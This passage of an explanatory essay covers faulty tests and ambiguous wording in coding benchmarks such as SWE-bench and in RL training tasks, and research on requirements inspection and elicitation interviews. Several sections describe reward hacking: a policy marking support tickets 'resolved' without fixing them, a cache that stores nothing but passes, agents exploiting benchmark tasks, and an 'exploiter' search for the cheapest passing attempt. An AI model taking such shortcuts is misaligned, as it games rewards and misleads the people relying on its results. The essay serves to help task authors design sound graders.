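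The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to have bad tests. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Some models passed faulty tasks anyway, so a high score on such tasks partly measures memorization. For example, one task required a new setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 drew on training data showing that a later version of the software had introduced it.

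OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its 731 public tasks add written requirements to each issue, but their hidden tests also come from the history of real projects. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had marked 286 tasks as suspicious, and two reviews covered only those, so they would have missed any fault that the filter overlooked. One review, by AI agents with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 tasks as broken. The other, by five engineers per task, classed 249 as broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, which makes the 30% figure hard to check.

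Two other groups have since examined the same benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two language models whether each task's tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might write after reading the description but not the tests. Both models answered no for 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks where the answer to this question was already known, the pair caught 89% of the unfair tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

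One flagged task was to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test passed only if the field returned exactly "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the field already returned what the user had typed. A fix that did the same for enormous years stopped the crash but failed the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the unfair tests and reran them on 2,186 patches that had failed. This time 61% passed, but some of these patches may still be wrong, since loosening a test can also let bad patches through. When they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is therefore better evidence of unfair tests than the 61% alone.

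*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 Pro tasks. About half of the changes were to the grading software and its environment. By their count, 141 tasks had an unstated requirement as their main problem, and another 15 had a contradiction between text and tests. Together these make up 21% of the benchmark. The estimates of 21%, 30% and 35% differ partly because each group counted different faults.

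After the repairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. This suggests that much of the old benchmark's apparent difficulty came from mismatch. But the repair process used failed attempts by Opus 5 and one other model to find suspicious tasks, which probably raised Opus 5's score.

Dan and colleagues note that training environments for coding agents use the same format as these benchmarks, but none of the audits measured how common such faults are in training data.

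### Examples to show and tests to hide

Examples in a task statement should help a policy the same way Fit tables helped the students, by supplying facts that the sentence leaves out. One line about the Lees would show that two people who share an email address are separate customers.

An example that the grader also uses becomes a target. Human teams intend this, and FitNesse's *Automated Acceptance Tests* recommends writing tests first "so programmers can code to the tests". A programmer who does this still knows what the vouchers are for and expects the owner to look at the export. If the grader runs only the three published examples, a policy gets the full reward for any of the 32 rules, and training does not favor the sensible ones.

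The grader therefore needs hidden tests as well. They can apply the same rules to new data, such as a different couple in a list of 500 customers, so that a lookup table fails. If the task statement says to keep the newer record, a hidden test can also put that record first in the file to catch a program that always keeps the last one.

Hidden tests should check only behavior that the task specifies. An author can verify this by marking the sentence or example that determines each test's expected result. The shop's three examples, for instance, don't determine the result of a test in which Ann keeps her email address but changes her phone number. Merging her records is the common-sense choice, but a shop with a cautious policy might keep both. The author should add a fourth example covering this case or drop the test.

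Dan and colleagues followed a simple rule. If the original fix adds a behavior that a hidden test checks, the instructions must state the behavior, but not how the fix achieves it. The same rule works for training tasks. Most of their repairs were short. In one task, the test expected a program's name to be "Sample", but a literal reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". They repaired the instructions by stating that the program removes the suffix. They discarded a task if its test depended on how the original code was written, because describing that code would have given away the solution.

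Task instructions can be too detailed. Some instructions in the old benchmark described the original fix file by file or included expected values copied from the tests. A policy trained on such tasks would practice transcribing the answer instead of solving the problem.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, implemented each set of repaired instructions. A repair counted only if this engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than rereading the text, but it relies on one reader, while Davis's test uses ten.

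Failed attempts can reveal ambiguities that a review of the task misses. Dan and colleagues first had an AI agent compare each task's text with its tests and the original fix, which flagged 161 tasks. They then had a language model judge whether rejected patches fitted a reasonable reading of the instructions, which flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the comparison had missed. People who build training tasks already have dozens of attempts at each one and could run this second check too.

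Attempts that pass the tests need to be read too. In one Pro task, the tests checked only how a new cache handled failures, so a cache that never stored anything passed. Dan and colleagues found that insufficient tests were the main fault in 34 tasks and discarded 33 of them.

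## Inspecting requirements by hand

The audits of coding benchmarks depended on close reading by engineers or language models. Software engineers have organized this kind of reading since 1976, when Michael Fagan described the inspection, a formal review in which several people search a document for defects. An inspection can start as soon as the document is written, before there is a program to test.

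A requirements inspection usually has four steps:

1. Several reviewers receive the document, with any instructions on how to read it.
2. Each reviewer reads it alone and records suspected defects on a form.
3. The reviewers combine their lists, often at a meeting, and remove false alarms.
4. The document's authors answer the remaining points and correct the text.

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) found no net gain from inspection meetings, because teams lost about as many defects from the reviewers' individual lists as they discovered together. Two replications had the same result. Meetings could still help with ambiguity, since two reviewers who both think a sentence is clear may discover that they read it differently. Kamsties and colleagues (2001) left the question of whether meetings help in this way for future work.

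### Three ways to read

In ad hoc reading, reviewers get no guidance and rely on their own experience. In checklist reading, they work through a list of questions, usually based on defects found in earlier inspections. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document and makes something from it. The "user" drafts a user manual, the "designer" sketches a high-level design, and the "tester" writes test cases.

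Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, give the tester five questions to answer while writing tests for each requirement:

- Is there enough information to identify what to test and how to judge the result?
- Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
- Will the test give the correct value in the correct units?
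- Could the programmer interpret the requirement differently, and would that affect the test?
- Does the requirement make sense, given what the tester knows about the application?

The fourth question is about ambiguity. Kamsties and colleagues criticize checklists that have readers simply judge whether a requirement is ambiguous, because the main difficulty is that readers don't notice the ambiguity. The tester's question is similar, but the tester has to write down an expected result while answering it, which probably makes a second interpretation easier to notice.

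### Testing a blocked safety signal

Kamsties and colleagues discuss three requirements for a safety system in a nuclear power plant. The system sends an emergency signal when the pressure falls below a "low" threshold. An operator can override this by pressing a "Block" button and end the block by pressing "Reset". The third requirement permits "a manual block" if and only if the pressure is below a "permit" threshold.

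A checklist of vague words and unclear pronouns finds nothing wrong with the third requirement. The obvious tests don't reveal a problem either: the system should accept the button below the threshold and refuse it above. But a careful tester also asks what happens when the pressure changes afterwards. Suppose that the low threshold is 90 and the permit threshold is 100:

| Step | Pressure | If "block" means pressing the button | If "block" means the blocked state |
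|---|---|---|---|
| The operator presses "Block" | 95 | Signal blocked | Signal blocked |
| The pressure recovers | 110 | Still blocked | The block ends |
| The pressure falls again | 85 | No emergency signal | Emergency signal |

The tester can't fill in the expected result for the last step without asking the plant's engineers. Under one reading, a forgotten block could suppress the signal in a real accident.

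Kamsties and colleagues found the same ambiguity with an interaction table. For each requirement, the reviewer lists the others that affect it and notes whether they constrain it, add detail or affect it in some other way. Here the third requirement constrains the second, but the reviewer can't tell whether it limits the pressing or the state that follows. The table is meant to catch ambiguities between requirements that may be pages apart, which a reviewer checking one sentence at a time can easily miss.

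### What the experiments found

Porter and colleagues tested a related method, defect-based reading, in which each reviewer looks for one class of defect. One checks data types, another safety properties, and a third ambiguity and missing information. In two university runs with 24 people each, these reviewers did about 35% better than those who read ad hoc or with a checklist, according to Basili and colleagues. They were no worse at finding defects outside their class. Checklists were no better than ad hoc reading.

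Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading with software developers at NASA, 12 in a pilot study in 1994 and 14 in a second run in 1995. The researchers planted defects in two general specifications, for a cash machine and a parking garage, and in two for NASA's flight software. The developers first reviewed one document of each kind with their usual method. Two days later, they each learned one of the three perspectives and used it on the other two documents. The table shows the share of defects they found.

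| Documents | One reader: usual / perspective | Team of three: usual / perspective | p-value for teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1994 | 20.6% / 24.9% | 44.3% / 52.9% | 0.066 |
| NASA, 1994 | 13.6% / 13.4% | 30.1% / 31.3% | 0.43 |
| General, 1995 | 24.6% / 32.1% | 48.2% / 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| NASA, 1995 | 47.2% / 51.2% | 79.3% / 85.3% | 0.039 |

The teams never met, so Basili and colleagues counted the defects that at least one of three readers had found and averaged this count over all possible teams. Practice may also explain part of the gain, because everyone used the usual method first and the new one second. Basili and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the experiment with a control group.

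The theory behind the method is that different roles find different defects, but the NASA results support this only weakly. If three readers each find a share d of the defects independently, together they find

1 − (1 − d)³.

For the general documents in 1995, this calculation gives 57% with the usual method and 69% with perspectives, a difference of 12 points, compared with an actual difference of 14. Most of the teams' gain could therefore have come from each reader finding more defects, though the calculation is rough because some defects are easier to find than others.

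Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, tested the theory directly. They divided 30 students equally among the three roles and gave each student either the cash machine document or the parking garage one. The roles did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them or which ones they found. In each document, the students found 24 defects, 10 of which were found by all three roles. Only 5 defects in one document and 3 in the other were found by a single role. A role counted as finding a defect if even one of its five readers on that document found it, which could overstate the overlap, but a statistical test that took the number of finders into account also showed no significant difference.

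Attempts to repeat the 1995 experiment on defect-based reading gave mixed results, which Regnell and colleagues summarize. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter and Votta) repeated it with 18 professional developers and confirmed the original findings. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) found no significant advantage for defect-based reading with 30 people in Bari. A group in Linköping also found none, and a group at Strathclyde found an advantage on only one of two documents.

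The three less successful replications took place in Europe. One suggested explanation is that a document in these experiments described a car's cruise control, which was less common there than in the United States. Another is the American participants' greater familiarity with the notation. Nobody has been able to test either explanation with the existing data, but both imply that instructions on how to read work best for people who already understand the subject.

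Perspective-based reading did better than ad hoc reading in experiments at NASA, Kaiserslautern and Maryland, but none of these compared it with a checklist. Ciolkowski (2009) combined the available experiments in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* and found that, on requirements documents, teams using perspectives were more effective than ad hoc teams but less effective than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias. The evidence favors giving reviewers some guidance, but it doesn't favor assigning them perspectives over giving them a good checklist. It also covers defects in general, so it doesn't show which method is best for finding ambiguity.

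### Inspecting for ambiguity

Kamsties and colleagues propose a separate checklist for ambiguity. Its questions include whether a word could mean either a process or its product, and whether "after" or "first" could refer to several events. They also adapt the checklist to the kind of system.

To do this, they study a modeling notation such as UML, a family of diagrams for describing software, and look for places where one sentence could produce two different diagrams. In UML, for example, a system can do something once when it enters a state or keep doing it for as long as the state lasts. The checklist can therefore have reviewers check whether "raise an alert" means a single alert or one that continues. Reviewers don't have to draw the diagrams, because the checklist already contains the choices they would have to make to draw them. Studying one notation took between one and three days.

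In experiments with students, teams of three spent a total of 4.5 hours on a document. They found 18% of its ambiguities with the general checklist and interaction table, and still only 25% with a version adapted to the type of system. Students who had built formal models reported 9%.

Dalpiaz, van der Schalk and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Terminological Ambiguity in User Stories*, compared inspection by hand with a tool. They looked for near-synonyms, such as "media gallery" in one user story and "gallery" in another, which leave readers wondering whether these are the same thing. The tool, REVV-Light, gives each pair of terms a score,

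(2 × similarity of the terms + similarity of their contexts) / 3,

and colors the terms accordingly. In an example with invented similarities of 0.34 and 0.66, "student" and "professor" score about 0.45. REVV-Light treats anything from 0.35 up as highly ambiguous, although no university would confuse the two.

Fifty-seven master's students worked in 28 groups. Each group spent 30 minutes searching one set of stories on paper and 30 minutes searching another with the REVV-Light tool. They found 37% of the ambiguous pairs on average by hand and 25% with the tool, a significant difference. Precision was 60% by hand and 51% with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Some students said the tool gave them tunnel vision, because they concentrated on colored words without reading the stories around them.

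The comparison favored searching by hand in some ways. Every group had already searched two sets by hand, while at least eight groups had little or no experience with the tool. The list of correct answers also came largely from other groups who had searched by hand without a time limit, so it may have favored pairs that people notice that way. Agreement between groups was very poor in any case. Four groups searched each set of stories, but of the 1,032 ambiguities tagged across all the sets, only two were tagged by all four groups. Another reviewer may therefore find new candidates, but the reviewers still have to decide which ones matter.

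### Why similar reviewers miss the same things

More reviewers help only if they notice different things. The earlier calculation for Davis's test assumed independent readers, so ten readers who each had a 25% chance of noticing a second reading would all miss it only about 6% of the time. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing half of the ambiguities, and that nobody with the reviewers' background would notice the other half. A single reviewer still finds 25% on average, but ten reviewers together miss about 50%, and a hundred would miss about as many.

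Persistent ambiguities, the kind that survived several inspections at Ribeiro's company, are close to invisible in this sense. Some depend on habits of language that nearly everyone shares, such as putting "only" in the wrong place. Others, like the one in the pump rule, depend on a shared assumption about the subject. A tester who imagines a calm tank would write a test in which the water level stays at 101 meters for five seconds. All four readings of the rule require the pumps to stop in that case, so the test doesn't reveal the ambiguity. Assigning roles changes what reviewers do with a requirement, but they can still miss this ambiguity if they don't think of waves in the tank.

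The NASA study offers some indirect evidence. Of the 23 defects that reviewers found in the cash machine document in the 1995 run, 5 turned up under all three perspectives. In one of the flight-software documents, 8 of 15 did. Several developers said they were tempted to return to their usual method on the NASA documents, and familiarity with the subject may have made the roles less distinct. Some defects may also have been more obvious than others.

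A review team therefore needs people with different knowledge as well as different instructions. For the pump rule, one operator who had seen the tank in use would probably have helped more than several extra programmers.

### Reviewing tasks for language models

Reviewers of tasks for language models have developed similar advice, mostly from experience. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench. That benchmark evaluates finished models, but much of the advice also applies to training tasks. Bercovich wants short instructions written for a capable engineer, and sees "every token as an opportunity to mistakenly add ambiguity". The instructions should still contain enough information that anyone who follows them passes the task's tests.

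In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W draws on her experience with Google's Gemini models to write about training. Most of her examples concern faulty software rather than faulty wording. In one, a simulated sales system returns outdated customer data. The model acts sensibly on this data but loses reward, so it learns to avoid the correct procedure.

Both writers' advice fits the roles of perspective-based reading, though neither uses its terms. The designer takes the role of a solver and works out a solution from the task statement and the environment alone. Bercovich warns about reference solutions that depend on something only the author knows. For example, an author who invents misspelled names for a set of invoices can easily write a solution that corrects exactly those misspellings. A good reference solution first runs commands that reveal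 the problem, as an agent would have to. If it goes straight to the answer, the statement may be missing a fact.

The tester writes tests from the statement and then compares them with the grader. This can expose missing checks as well as unrequested ones, such as a check that Bercovich criticizes for requiring the software library Pandas, which the task didn't mention.

The user asks whether a successful result would be useful. In one of Auriel W's examples, a customer-support agent earns a reward when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so the model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. The fault could be hard to notice in the task's wording, because "resolve the ticket" can mean changing its status or fixing the customer's problem.

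Reviewers also need to read actual attempts, since the task statement would not show that the sales data is stale. Bercovich recommends running five attempts at a time, then asking whether the failures have something in common and whether the task was difficult or unfair. Auriel W sorts failures into those caused by the model and those caused by the environment. If the environment fails more than 5% of the time, she advises fixing it before doing anything else. These are rules of thumb, and neither writer reports an experiment comparing ways to review tasks.

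### Looking for the cheapest passing attempt

Training tasks also need a reader who looks for ways to earn the reward with as little useful work as possible. Human projects rarely needed this role, because a programmer who delivered something useless would have to answer to the customer. Security testers do look for ways to abuse a system, but they usually imagine an outside attacker rather than the person building it.

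This reader, who could be called the exploiter, starts with the grader and looks for the attempt a that solves

minimize cost(a) subject to R(a) = 1,

where cost(a) is the effort the attempt takes and R(a) = 1 means full reward. If the task's author would reject that attempt, the grader needs another check. A policy doesn't necessarily minimize effort, but a simple trick is more likely to turn up among its attempts than a complicated one, and may succeed more reliably than honest work.

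Suppose that the support task concerns a customer who was charged twice. The exploiter might go through several rounds:

| What the grader checks | Cheapest passing attempt | What the author adds |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket says "resolved" | Click "resolve" | A check that the customer received a refund |
| The customer also received a refund | Refund everyone who complains | A customer who was charged correctly |
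| Only the customer who was charged twice received a refund | Look up the charges and refund the duplicate | Nothing, if the amount is also correct |

The search can stop when the author would accept the lowest-effort attempt anyone can find. The search may also reveal an unclear instruction. In the second round, the author has to decide whether an unhappy customer who was charged correctly should still get a refund, and the task statement has to include that decision if the grader will check it.

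Bercovich automates part of this work by asking agents to hack each proposed task and examining the attempts that succeed. Another suggestion is to show agents information about the tests and see whether they do better than expected. An audit that Bercovich helped carry out found that agents could exploit more than 15% of the tasks in five public benchmarks. A search that finds no exploit is less conclusive than one that does, because a later model may find a trick that the reviewers missed.

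The solver and the tester should finish before they see the grader, and someone else should play the exploiter. Someone who has seen the grader can no longer judge what a newcomer would learn from the statement. Similarly, Basili and colleagues never gave anyone the same document twice, because readers can't forget the defects they have already found.

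## Ambiguity as a clue to what was left unsaid

Inspectors look for ambiguities to remove them. An ambiguous phrase can also be useful while the customer is still available, because asking her about it may reveal something she hadn't thought to mention. Requirements engineers have long disagreed about whether a specification may contain ambiguity while such questions are still open.

### Settling it now or later

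According to Berry and colleagues, Davis and Parnas consider ambiguity unacceptable because a misreading can be disastrous in design and implementation. Mullery, Gause and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen tolerate it for a time. The dispute partly reflects the earlier distinction between poor expression and missing information, but the two sides also disagree about when a project should make its decisions.

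Goguen argues that ordinary language lets requirements develop gradually, so nobody has to resolve a conflict before the trade-offs are clear. A deliberately ambiguous sentence can also let parties agree on a document when a precise sentence would divide them, which he says is common in large government-financed projects. Mullery argues that requirements keep changing, and a very precise document takes more work to update each time. Gause worries about ambiguity that nobody notices, but he welcomes open conflict because it exposes problems.

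Goguen and Linde add in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation* (1993) that clients often cannot know exactly what they need until they have seen models and explored alternatives. Goguen and Luqi make a stronger claim in *Formal Methods and Social Context in Software Development* (1995). Their "retrospective hypothesis" is that the real requirements become clear only once the system is working successfully in its organization. They argue for this from the nature of social life and do not measure it. The hypothesis fits Parnas's pump rule less well than some other cases, because the tank had waves from the start, and postponing the decision would have helped only if someone had known there was a decision to make.

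### What customers know and do not say

*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that a customer has but for any reason does not pass to the analyst who interviews her about the requirements. According to *Unknown knowns* (2011), she may keep quiet for her own advantage, not see that the knowledge matters, be unable to put it into words, or not realize that she has it.

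Goguen and Linde use shoelaces to illustrate how hard it is to put an activity into words. People are very bad at describing how they tie their shoelaces, because they learned by watching. A sailor may do better, since sailors have names for the parts of a knot. Goguen and Linde advise against asking people to describe activities they don't normally describe, or at least against believing the answers.

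Leaving things unsaid usually saves time. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that this works as long as people share an understanding of what they leave out. When they don't, the analyst may have no reason to ask about it. One of Ferrari's customers, an art historian, wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. The analyst asked whether the pictures were JPEG or TIFF files. The customer asked whether this mattered, then explained that no digital archive existed. The analyst found this out by luck, through a question based on a false assumption. An odd or ambiguous phrase gives an analyst a better reason to ask about what was left unsaid.

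### From a puzzling remark to a question

Ferrari conducted 34 practice interviews with 18 people who played customers. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine and agronomy, and seven were software engineers. They brought their own ideas for new software and talked freely about them. Ferrari and colleagues used notes and recordings to collect 232 remarks that Ferrari had found ambiguous.

They count a remark as ambiguous if the analyst gives it a different meaning from the customer's, or cannot give it any meaning. This is broader than the usual definition, because a remark with only one reasonable reading can still puzzle someone who doesn't know the field. In their account, the analyst first looks for a meaning and then checks whether it fits what he already believes about the project. For a piece of information k,

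accessible(k) = interpretable(k) ∧ acceptable(k),

where "accessible" means that the analyst has correctly taken in what the customer meant. To be acceptable, k has to fit the goals of the system, the requirements so far, the analyst's knowledge of the field and his rough idea of how the system will work. Things can go wrong in five ways:

| What the analyst finds | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
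| No meaning | The art historian mentions the "connoisseurship method" |
| A meaning that does not fit | A customer who wants bus waiting times also asks where the bus is |
| Two meanings that both fit | "Areas", on a website for proposing laws, could be places or topics |
| One wrong meaning that does not fit | In a fitness game, "create" a character sounds like choosing one at the start, but the customer means that it develops through exercise |
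| One wrong meaning that fits | "Tap control" for a windshield wiper |

The bus example shows how a puzzling remark can lead to a hidden goal:

1. The customer wants to know how long he has to wait. He also asks for "a kind of mapping" between the time left and the position of the bus.
2. The analyst understands the words. The app should show where the bus is.
3. He compares this with the goals he knows. The only one is to find out the waiting time, and a number of minutes would be enough for that.
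4. He asks what the position is for.
5. The customer explains that he wants to know whether the bus is far away or stuck in traffic. If it is stuck, he may choose another means of transport, possibly from another street.

In the formula's terms, the remark was interpretable but not acceptable, because it did not fit the known goals. The answer also gives the analyst a new question to ask, such as whether the app should suggest other routes. If he had written down "show the position of the bus", the programmers could have built exactly that without helping the customer decide whether to leave.

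The last row of the table, unconscious disambiguation with a wrong result, is the most dangerous case because the analyst has no reason to question a wrong meaning that fits. The wiper's customer asked for "a voice control or tap control", and the analyst pictured a driver tapping with his hand. Later the customer said that he did not want to use his hands. The analyst asked about the contradiction and learned that the customer wanted to imitate the sound of tapping with his voice.

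An analyst can also uncover such mistakes by summarizing what he has heard. *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering* (Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues) describes a property valuer who finds similar properties and then compares them with the one she is valuing. She complained that "this work" took a long time. The analyst thought she meant the comparison, and learned that she meant the search only from her reaction to his summary. Without the summary, he might have specified software to speed up the comparison instead.

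Some questions reveal things that the customer had not worked out either. A physician said that his diagnostic software should reduce unnecessary visits to skin specialists, then gave an example of a family doctor prescribing the wrong drug. When the analyst pointed out that this was a different problem, the physician hesitated for ten seconds and changed the main goal to helping family doctors recognize potentially severe conditions. This supports Goguen's view that customers can discover their requirements along the way, although this physician needed a question and not just time.

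Ferrari and colleagues counted 91% of the ambiguities in interviews with software engineers as revealing something previously unstated or unknown, and 96% of those in interviews with experts in other fields. These figures are weak evidence of the method's value, because almost any answer to a clarifying question counts as new knowledge and the researchers judged their own interviews. They warn readers not to treat the figures as empirical confirmation. A fairer test would compare what an analyst learns by asking about ambiguities with what they learn from ordinary follow-up questions.

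### Listening to the interview again

During an interview, an analyst has to listen, take notes and think of the next question at the same time. In *Interview Review*, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues tested whether a recording of the interview would reveal ambiguities the analyst had missed. They paired 42 students at two universities, one in the United States and one in Australia, for 21 interviews. One student in each pair played a customer with an idea for a mobile app and a budget of $30,000, and the other had up to 30 minutes to find out what the customer wanted.

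Each analyst then listened to a recording of their own interview, and each student who had played a customer listened to another pair's. Both groups stopped the recording whenever they would have asked a question, such as "What is the purpose of this?" or "Do you mean A or B?", and wrote the question down. Analysts also marked the questions they had already asked during the interview.

| Who noticed the ambiguity | Share of all ambiguities |
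|---|---|
| Only the analyst, during the interview | 30% |
| Only the analyst, on the recording | 26% |
| Only the outside reviewer | 37% |
| The analyst during the interview, and the reviewer | 2% |
| Both, on the recording | 5% |

The students found 32% of the ambiguities during the interviews, an average of about five per interview. They found the other 68%, about eleven per interview, only from the recordings. Analysts and outside reviewers mostly found different ambiguities. In an earlier exploratory study, two experienced reviewers listened to ten student interviews, and the analysts had missed 46% of the ambiguities.

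The 68% is a share of the questions somebody wanted to ask, some of which may have been pointless. An analyst with half an hour may also have noticed an unclear remark and decided it could wait. The small overlap could mean that two listeners know different things, or that people choose somewhat arbitrarily where to stop a recording.

The statistical tests don't settle this, because they only reject the hypothesis that the average number of additional ambiguities is zero. A count can't be negative, so a single additional ambiguity in one interview makes that hypothesis false for the interviews studied. The share found only during the interview also differed between the universities, at 35% in the United States and 8% in Australia. Spoletini and colleagues suggest this is because the American students' training had focused more on ambiguity.

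Listening to the interview again took about twice as long as the interview itself, though many students did not note how long they took. Nobody asked the customers the new questions, so a later study would have to test whether the answers would have improved the software.

### When an open sentence is a fault

Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides of the dispute by distinguishing ambiguity from abstraction, where a text omits some detail, and from absence, where it contains nothing on some point. Their example is "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month." The sentence is ambiguous because the deadline may or may not cover the deletion. "Month" may be a useful abstraction if the customer doesn't care about the exact number of days. The content of the notification is absent, and the programmers cannot send a message without it.

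Whether an ambiguity is a fault depends, in this framework, on whether the writer and the reader recognize it:

| | Reader recognizes it | Reader does not |
|---|---|---|
| Writer recognizes it | The reader may choose any meaning, and all are correct | The result is correct but may be needlessly complicated |
| Writer does not | The reader may think the choice is free, and choose wrongly | The result is correct only by chance |

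If the customer left "month" open on purpose, a programmer who notices can add 30 days to the date, while one who doesn't may write a full calendar with leap years. If the customer meant a calendar month and did not see the ambiguity, the 30-day version is wrong, even though the programmer read the sentence carefully.

The table is based on the assumption that a writer who knows about an ambiguity accepts every meaning, which does not hold for Goguen's diplomatic sentences. Two departments may sign a vague rule because each expects its own interpretation to be used, and then any program will disappoint one of them.

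Gervasi and colleagues also note that a requirement can be ambiguous for one purpose and clear for another. If every meaning of "month" costs the same to implement, a manager can estimate the budget before anyone chooses one. This suggests a practical answer to the dispute. A team can leave an ambiguity open until a decision depends on it, as long as somebody has written down that it is open.

### Interviewing the author of a training task

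For a training task, the author has to make that decision and answer questions before training starts, because the grader scores the first attempt. The interview studies involved only people, so applying them to training tasks is an inference, but the method needs little adaptation. A colleague who has not seen the grader can read the task statement and write down every question he would ask.

In the earlier archive task, the script has to export old orders and invoices and "Delete them after 30 days." If a reviewer asks only whether "them" means the exported files or the original records, the author answers "the files" and no missing requirement comes up. If the reviewer also asks why the files must be deleted, she may say that the shop has promised its customers not to keep extra copies of their addresses. The script must then also delete any temporary copies it makes, which the task statement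 didn't mention. The author can add this requirement to the statement and a matching test to the grader.

A language model can suggest some of the questions by listing possible readings, and the points where those readings disagree show where to begin. But only the author can give the reason for the deletion, and a model that invents a plausible reason would hide the fact that the real one is missing.

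Some task authors will be unable to explain what they know. An experienced accountant who writes a bookkeeping task may check every total against the bank statement without thinking to mention it. Goguen and Linde's advice implies that a colleague should watch her do the task, or at least compare her solution with the task description step by step. Any step in her solution that the description gives no reason for may be tacit knowledge.

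### Leaving a task open on purpose

Users will keep writing ambiguous requests, so a policy may need practice with them. A task author who wants to provide that practice has to decide what the grader will reward. If the grader accepts only one reading and nothing in the task points to it, training rewards lucky guesses.

A grader that accepts every reasonable reading avoids this, but it gives the model no practice in working out what the author wanted, since success on any reading earns the same reward. Training may also favor easier readings, because a reading that succeeds in 90% of attempts earns more reward on average than one that succeeds in 50%. Accepting every reasonable reading suits real design choices, such as the color of a button, better than questions of intent.

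To teach inference, the task writer can put the evidence in the environment. The archive folder might contain a note that the shop must keep its invoices for seven years. The grader can then fairly fail a script that deletes the invoices, because a careful reader could have worked out from the note what "them" had to mean.

When there is no such evidence, the policy should sometimes ask. Suppose that a simulated user answers questions truthfully, that each question costs c, and that a correct result earns 1. If the most likely reading is right with probability p, guessing earns p on average and asking earns 1 − c, so asking pays when

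c < 1 − p.

In the earlier example, there was about a 92% chance that "remove duplicates" meant keeping one copy of each value. With the concert tickets, the more likely reading, at 75%, was to remove every repeated number. If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, the policy should guess in the first case, for an expected reward of 0.92 instead of 0.90, and ask in the second, for 0.90 instead of 0.75.

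This works only if the intended readings in the tasks vary about as often as they do among real users. If the author always intends the common reading, the policy can always guess correctly and doesn't learn to ask. If she always chooses the rare one to make the tasks harder, the policy learns not to rely on the usual meaning of ordinary language.

A grader could instead reward the policy for stating which reading it chose. But the policy can earn that reward by listing assumptions in every answer, even when the task is clear. The task author therefore also needs clear tasks in which an unnecessary question or warning lowers the score.
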